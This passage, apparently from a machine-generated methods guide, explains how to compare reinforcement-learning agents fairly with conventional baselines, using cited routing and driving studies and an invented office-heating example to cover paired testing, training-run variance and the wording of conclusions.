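$$1 - \frac{2e^{-2}}{1-e^{-2}} \approx 0.69$$

so the networks carried about 31 per cent less traffic than the papers reported. Comparing the agents with one another could not reveal the error, because it affected all of them equally.

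A small change to the baseline can also remove a modest lead. Doherty and Beghelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Graph Attention for Routing and Wavelength Assignment*, studied a network in which connections never end, so the network gradually fills up. Out of 10,000 requests, their agent accepted about 2.5 per cent more than the best earlier agent, but only 1.2 per cent more than the shortest-route rule with five routes, ranked by number of links (about 7,179 requests against 7,094). With two routes, the rule accepted 7,190, because refusing requests that needed long routes left room for more requests on short ones. They trained the agent with five routes to match the earlier study, so an agent limited to two might also have done better.

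In 2026 a learned method finally beat the stronger rules. In *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing*, Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026) trained an agent based on a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. On the standard test networks, it beat the five earlier agents and the best conventional rules, and allowed the network to carry up to 13 per cent more traffic. On larger networks, with up to 143 nodes, it gained up to 4 per cent over the best competing method.

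This is much stronger evidence than a win over DeepRMSA, but the agent had information that the shortest-route rules don't use. For each block of frequencies in use, it could see how much longer the connection would last. The researchers chose this input because it worked better than showing only which blocks were occupied. The result therefore supports the system claim for an operator who knows when connections will end, but it doesn't settle the method claim.

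### When a learned-only comparison is the right test

Comparing only learned methods is the right way to judge a change to a learning algorithm. Patel and colleagues ran two versions of Gelato on Puffer, one trained with extra weight on unusual connections and one without. The weighted version stalled 75 per cent less than an existing algorithm called CausalSim, and the unweighted version stalled 45 per cent less. The weighted version therefore stalled about 55 per cent less than the unweighted one, which is enough to conclude, without testing a conventional method, that the weighting probably helped. A more serious weakness is that the researchers deployed only the best of four training runs for each version, so some of the difference could be luck.

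For a similar reason, *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) compares its driving planner only with other learned planners. It leaves out methods that rely heavily on rules to correct a learned plan, because the aim was to measure what the planner had learned. Its training method raised a mediocre planner to first or second place among the learned planners on every nuPlan test, which supports a claim about the training method. But a car company could also use those correcting rules, or a planner made entirely of rules, so it would need to see both in the comparison before choosing this planner.

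Some tasks have no working conventional method. For an agent that learns to play an unfamiliar video game from the screen image, other agents may be the only automatic methods available for comparison. Beating them supports the claim that it is the best automatic method tested, but its usefulness depends on what people do now. They may perform the task themselves or leave it undone, and an evaluator can compare the agent with either.

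Researchers should check that conventional methods fail before leaving them out. Driving researchers had widely assumed that rules would fail, but a rule from 2000 beat the learned planners. Strong conventional methods are easy to overlook in other fields too. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) examines the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly connected. Specialised conventional solvers exist for this problem, but papers proposing new algorithms usually test those algorithms against only a few selected baselines.

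Beating only learned methods can also support a practical claim indirectly, if one of those methods has already beaten a well-tuned practitioner baseline under the same conditions. For example, the tuned *CaRL* agent scored higher than PDM-Closed on nuPlan, so a planner that beat *CaRL* on the same tests would also have beaten PDM-Closed. It might still lose to the newer rule-based planner from 2026. Running that rule-based planner as well would settle the question, and unlike another learned agent, it needs no training.

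## Designing and reporting a fair test

A researcher who adds a conventional method to a comparison still has to decide what objective it should optimize, what information it receives, who tunes it and how many runs are enough. Deciding all this before training anything is safest, because a researcher who has seen the results can easily adjust the choices until the new method wins.

This example returns to office heating, with invented figures throughout. The existing predictive controller holds the rooms at 21 °C during working hours and assumes that the outdoor temperature will not change. A research team wants to replace it with an agent that receives a weather forecast.

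### Writing the plan

The plan starts by stating the claim to be tested. In *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) warn that "our method is better" is often too vague to test, and ask researchers to specify where, how and why a method works. The team's system claim could be that the agent costs less than the existing controller in this office in winter and adds at most one cold hour a week. Its method claim could be that reinforcement learning produces cheaper policies than predictive control when both have the same cost function, forecast and tuning budget.

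Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends choosing one primary evaluation metric tied to the claim, plus a few secondary ones to report even if they are unflattering. Here the primary metric is weekly cost, which is the energy bill plus £5 for every working hour below 20 °C. The number of these cold hours is a secondary metric. The plan should also state the smallest difference between methods that would matter and the grounds for excluding a run. A failed training run should usually count as a result, because leaving it out makes the agent look better than it is.

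The team then lists what each side receives:

| | Existing controller | Matched controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Hold 21 °C | Lowest cost | Lowest cost |
| Information set | Room and outdoor temperatures, timetable | The same, plus a 24-hour forecast | The same as the matched controller |
| Tuning budget | None beyond its installation | Two engineer-days, 200 simulated trials | Two researcher-days, 50 trial settings |
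| Configured by | The building's engineer | An outside control engineer | The research team |

The information row is easy to get wrong because a method can infer information it wasn't given. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to pick up a ball in a small grid world within 32 steps, for a reward that shrank with time. A neural network with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without. Such a network can remember its surroundings, but it can also count its steps, and either ability might explain the gap. In a longer experiment on new maps, a memoryless network of the same size succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time when it was given the step number, compared with 95.0 per cent for the network with memory.

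That experiment's plan had required a lead of at least 15 points. The remaining 3.3 points were probably not due to chance (p = 0.041 after correction), but Reveron-Fonseca still reported the claim as unsupported. Without the threshold, the same result could have been reported as a significant win.

The last row of the table matters because researchers rarely find that their own method loses. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews methods for data sets in which one class is rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported it as the best overall. The exception was the only study with a plan registered in advance, although one case can't show that registration made the difference. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) describes new methods that almost always win in their inventors' papers but have mixed results in independent tests.

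An outside engineer who wants the controller to do well is therefore a useful safeguard. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) suggests another safeguard, testing new methods on tasks and metrics that other people have already set.

### Testing both methods on the same weather

A cold week can double the heating bill, while a better controller might save a few per cent. The team should therefore replay the same recorded weeks for both methods, using weeks that neither side saw during training or tuning, and analyse the difference within each week. Here are five such weeks for the matched controller and one trained agent:

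| Weekly cost (£) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controller | 190 | 320 | 255 | 380 | 285 | 286 |
| Agent | 180 | 315 | 242 | 368 | 280 | 277 |
| Difference | 10 | 5 | 13 | 12 | 5 | 9 |

The standard deviation is about £71 for each method's costs but only £3.8 for the paired differences. The 95 per cent interval for the agent's average saving is £4 to £14. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the ten costs as independent, the interval would run from −£95 to £113. Reaching the same precision without pairing would require about 700 times as many weeks.

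The reason is the last term in the variance of the average difference over n weeks:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' costs and ρ is the correlation between them. Here ρ is above 0.99, because the weather drives both costs. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing is worth 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs, which is ten times as many at a correlation of 0.9. Pairing gains nothing if ρ is zero, and makes the estimate less precise if ρ is negative.

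Researchers can also pair whole training runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained simulated governments with and without a universal basic income, using the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for both runs in each pair. Over 44 runs, the basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval was 0.027 to 0.052, while the unpaired interval included zero.

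Giving both methods the same seed does not guarantee the same conditions. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain that a simulator usually takes its random numbers from a single sequence. If the agent uses one of them to choose an action, every later event receives a different number, so the two methods soon face different random events. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), a study of robot control, therefore analysed its results as independent even though it reused seeds across conditions.

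Krishnamachari's remedy is to generate the exogenous series once, replay it for both methods and give each method a separate source of random numbers for its own choices. Some random events, such as someone opening a window, arise only during the run. For these, Buffalo and colleagues calculate each random number from the identity of the event, for example "window 12, Tuesday, 10:00", so that the order of earlier events has no effect. As a simple placebo check, the team adds a random draw that should change nothing and reruns the simulation. If the result changes, the pairing is broken, although an unchanged result does not prove that the pairing works.

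Two methods cannot control the same real building on the same day. Instead, the team can pair neighbouring weeks and toss a coin to decide which method goes first, leaving out the first day after each switch because the walls still hold heat from the previous method. This is weaker than replay, but it avoids testing one method in a milder winter than the other.

### Training runs and test episodes

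The five paired weeks suggest that one trained agent is cheaper than the controller, but they provide no evidence about whether another training run would produce an equally good agent. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to studying rats in a maze. Running one rat many times measures that rat's ability precisely, but a claim about the breed requires many rats. Likewise, testing one agent for a thousand weeks still samples only one training run.

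Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show that a single run can mislead. In three runs with the same reward, they trained a language model to decide when to join a conversation, then measured how much the content of its written reasoning influenced its decisions. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who stopped after one run could have confidently reported a positive or a negative effect, depending on the run.

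For a method claim, the team should therefore average each agent's paired differences over all the test weeks and run the test on these averages, one per training run. A sign-flip test is a simple choice. If the methods were equally good and the differences symmetric around zero, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is the share of all possible sign patterns that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five runs have only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six runs.

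*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-grid tasks, applies this test to pairs of single episodes, with 10 to 50 episodes for each of five seeds. The resulting 50 or more pairs give much smaller p-values, but these p-values apply only to the five trained agents, not to the algorithm that produced them.

The predictive controller has no training runs to repeat. But if an automatic search chose its settings, the team should repeat that search, because another search might choose different settings.

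More test weeks and more training runs reduce different parts of the uncertainty. Adapting Reveron-Fonseca's formula to the office, the variance of the average saving is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n_{\text{run}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{week}}^2}{n_{\text{week}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{n_{\text{run}}\,n_{\text{week}}}$$

where the three variances reflect differences between training runs, differences between weeks, and everything else. Testing each agent for longer does not affect the first term. In the grid world, detecting a gap of 5 points took 43 pairs of training runs, and evaluating every agent three times instead of once reduced this only to 36.

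The second term matters for claims about new conditions. The grid-world study needed 21 pairs of runs to estimate the gap to within 5 points on the 64 maps it tested, but 178 to estimate it that closely for maps in general. Similarly, if all the office's test weeks came from one mild winter, extra training runs would not show how the agent handles a harsh one.

Some methods vary more between training runs than others. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested four learned policies on a robot arm. Repeated training made no more difference to one policy than chance would explain, but for another it affected whether the arm started moving at all. A pilot can estimate this variation, but a very small one may mislead. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a collection of safety tests, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three because the first three had happened to give similar results.

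### Testing one fixed policy

The office's owner will install one agent and may not care how other training runs would have turned out. For a claim about that agent, the test week is the right unit of analysis, and a single training run is enough. The team must choose the agent using weeks other than the test weeks, because if it picks the best of ten agents on the test weeks, that agent's score is probably due partly to luck.

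Tests of a fixed policy can also stop early. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two robot policies by updating a running total after each trial:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr], \qquad X_0 = 1$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, scaled between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 based only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, X does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore check X after every trial and stop once it reaches 20. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test would produce too many false wins. Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70 per cent fewer trials than with fixed-size tests.

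### When full matching is impossible

An evaluator who cannot equalise the two sides can sometimes bound the effect of the difference. Suppose nobody kept the old weather forecasts, so the team cannot give the controller realistic ones. The team can run the controller once without a forecast, which costs £316 a week, and once with the actual weather, which costs £296. A well-configured controller with ordinary forecasts should fall between the two. An agent that costs £290 with ordinary forecasts beats both versions and one that costs £320 loses to both, but the test is inconclusive for an agent that costs £305.

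A mismatch does less harm if it favours the losing side, so an agent's win over a better-informed human expert is still convincing. If the expert wins, the reason could be either skill or information. The evaluator can at least give the expert the metric in writing and the usual amount of time. A claim about experts in general needs several experts, for the same reason that a claim about an algorithm needs several training runs.

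A closed commercial tool may have an undisclosed objective and even contain learned components. The evaluator can ask the supplier or an experienced user to configure it, test the settings it exposes, and record the version. The conclusion should then apply only to that version with those settings, not to learning in general, because nobody outside the company knows what the agent was compared with.

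When a baseline has no stated objective, practitioners can choose several metrics before the test. If the agent wins on all of them, the result supports the system claim however a user weights the metrics. It doesn't support the method claim, because nobody tuned the baseline for those metrics. If the agent wins on some metrics and the baseline wins on others, the researcher should report the trade-off.

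### A model table and two conclusions

Suppose the team trains ten agents and chooses one for installation using separate weeks. It then tests all ten on 20 held-out weeks against four versions of the predictive controller. The chosen agent costs £289 a week, with 1.1 cold hours, and the ten agents average £297. The table gives invented results for the four controllers and the agents' savings against each, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

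| Controller | Weekly cost | Cold hours | Chosen agent saves | Ten agents save on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 21 °C, no forecast (existing) | £352 | 0.5 | £63 (57 to 69) | £55 (48 to 62) |
| Holds 21 °C, forecast | £338 | 0.4 | £49 (44 to 54) | £41 (34 to 48) |
| Lowest cost, no forecast | £316 | 1.3 | £27 (23 to 31) | £19 (12 to 26) |
| Lowest cost, forecast | £300 | 1.0 | £11 (9 to 13) | £3 (−4 to 10) |

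The intervals for the chosen agent reflect variation between weeks. Those in the last column reflect variation between training runs and apply only to these 20 weeks.

A headline could truthfully announce that reinforcement learning cut heating costs by 18 per cent, but most readers would take it as a claim about learning. A conclusion that matches the evidence for the system claim would be:

> Over 20 held-out winter weeks in this office, the chosen agent cost £63 less per week than the existing controller (95 per cent interval £57 to £69). It caused 0.6 more cold hours a week (0.4 to 0.8), within the one-hour limit set before the test. A predictive controller with the same objective and forecast would have saved £52 a week.

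The last sentence is important to the owner, who may prefer to adjust the existing controller. The conclusion for the method claim is weaker:

> With the same objective and forecast, and similar tuning effort, ten training runs produced agents that saved an average of £3 a week compared with the predictive controller (95 per cent interval −£4 to £10). The test did not establish that reinforcement learning leads to better decisions in this office.

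The second conclusion does not mean that the methods are equally good. As Bista notes, a wide interval may mean that the researchers ran too few experiments. To claim that the agents are nearly as good, the team would have had to set a margin in advance. With a margin of £5, the result would support the claim that the agents are not materially worse, because the interval goes no lower than −£4.

The chosen agent clearly beat the matched controller, but it is one of ten agents, so its win does not support the claim about the method. The team could redefine its method as training ten agents and keeping the one that performs best on separate weeks. Each observation would then be a set of ten training runs, and the team has only one set.

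### Which versions to run first

The full design has eight versions because the agent and the controller can each pursue either objective, with or without the forecast. Training the agent's four versions ten times each would take 40 runs, plus new searches for training settings. The controller's versions usually need much less computation, as simulated annealing did in the chip-placement dispute.

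The team should start by comparing its proposed agent, the existing controller and the fully matched controller. These three are enough to test both claims. If the matched controller clearly wins, the team can drop the method claim without training more agents.

The two partly matched controllers come next, because they require no extra training and show how much of the gap comes from the objective and how much from the forecast. Without them, the team should report only the combined gap, because the two effects may overlap heavily, as they did for the lunch boxes, or hardly at all. In the grid world, the step number added 26.6 points for a large memoryless network and 28.8 for a small one, so the order of the changes made little difference. Retraining the agent without the forecast is worthwhile if the forecast might be unavailable in use, or if the claim is that a learned agent makes better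 use of forecasts. Training an agent to hold 21 °C can usually come last.

The number of training runs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. Krishnamachari gives a rule of thumb for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap Δ:

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between runs, which is about £10 for the ten agents. Detecting a true lead of £5 a week would take about 32 runs, and a lead of £3 about 90. Over a heating season of 25 weeks, £3 a week comes to £75, so the owner has no reason to pay for 80 more training runs. A researcher who wants to know whether learning finds better decisions might.
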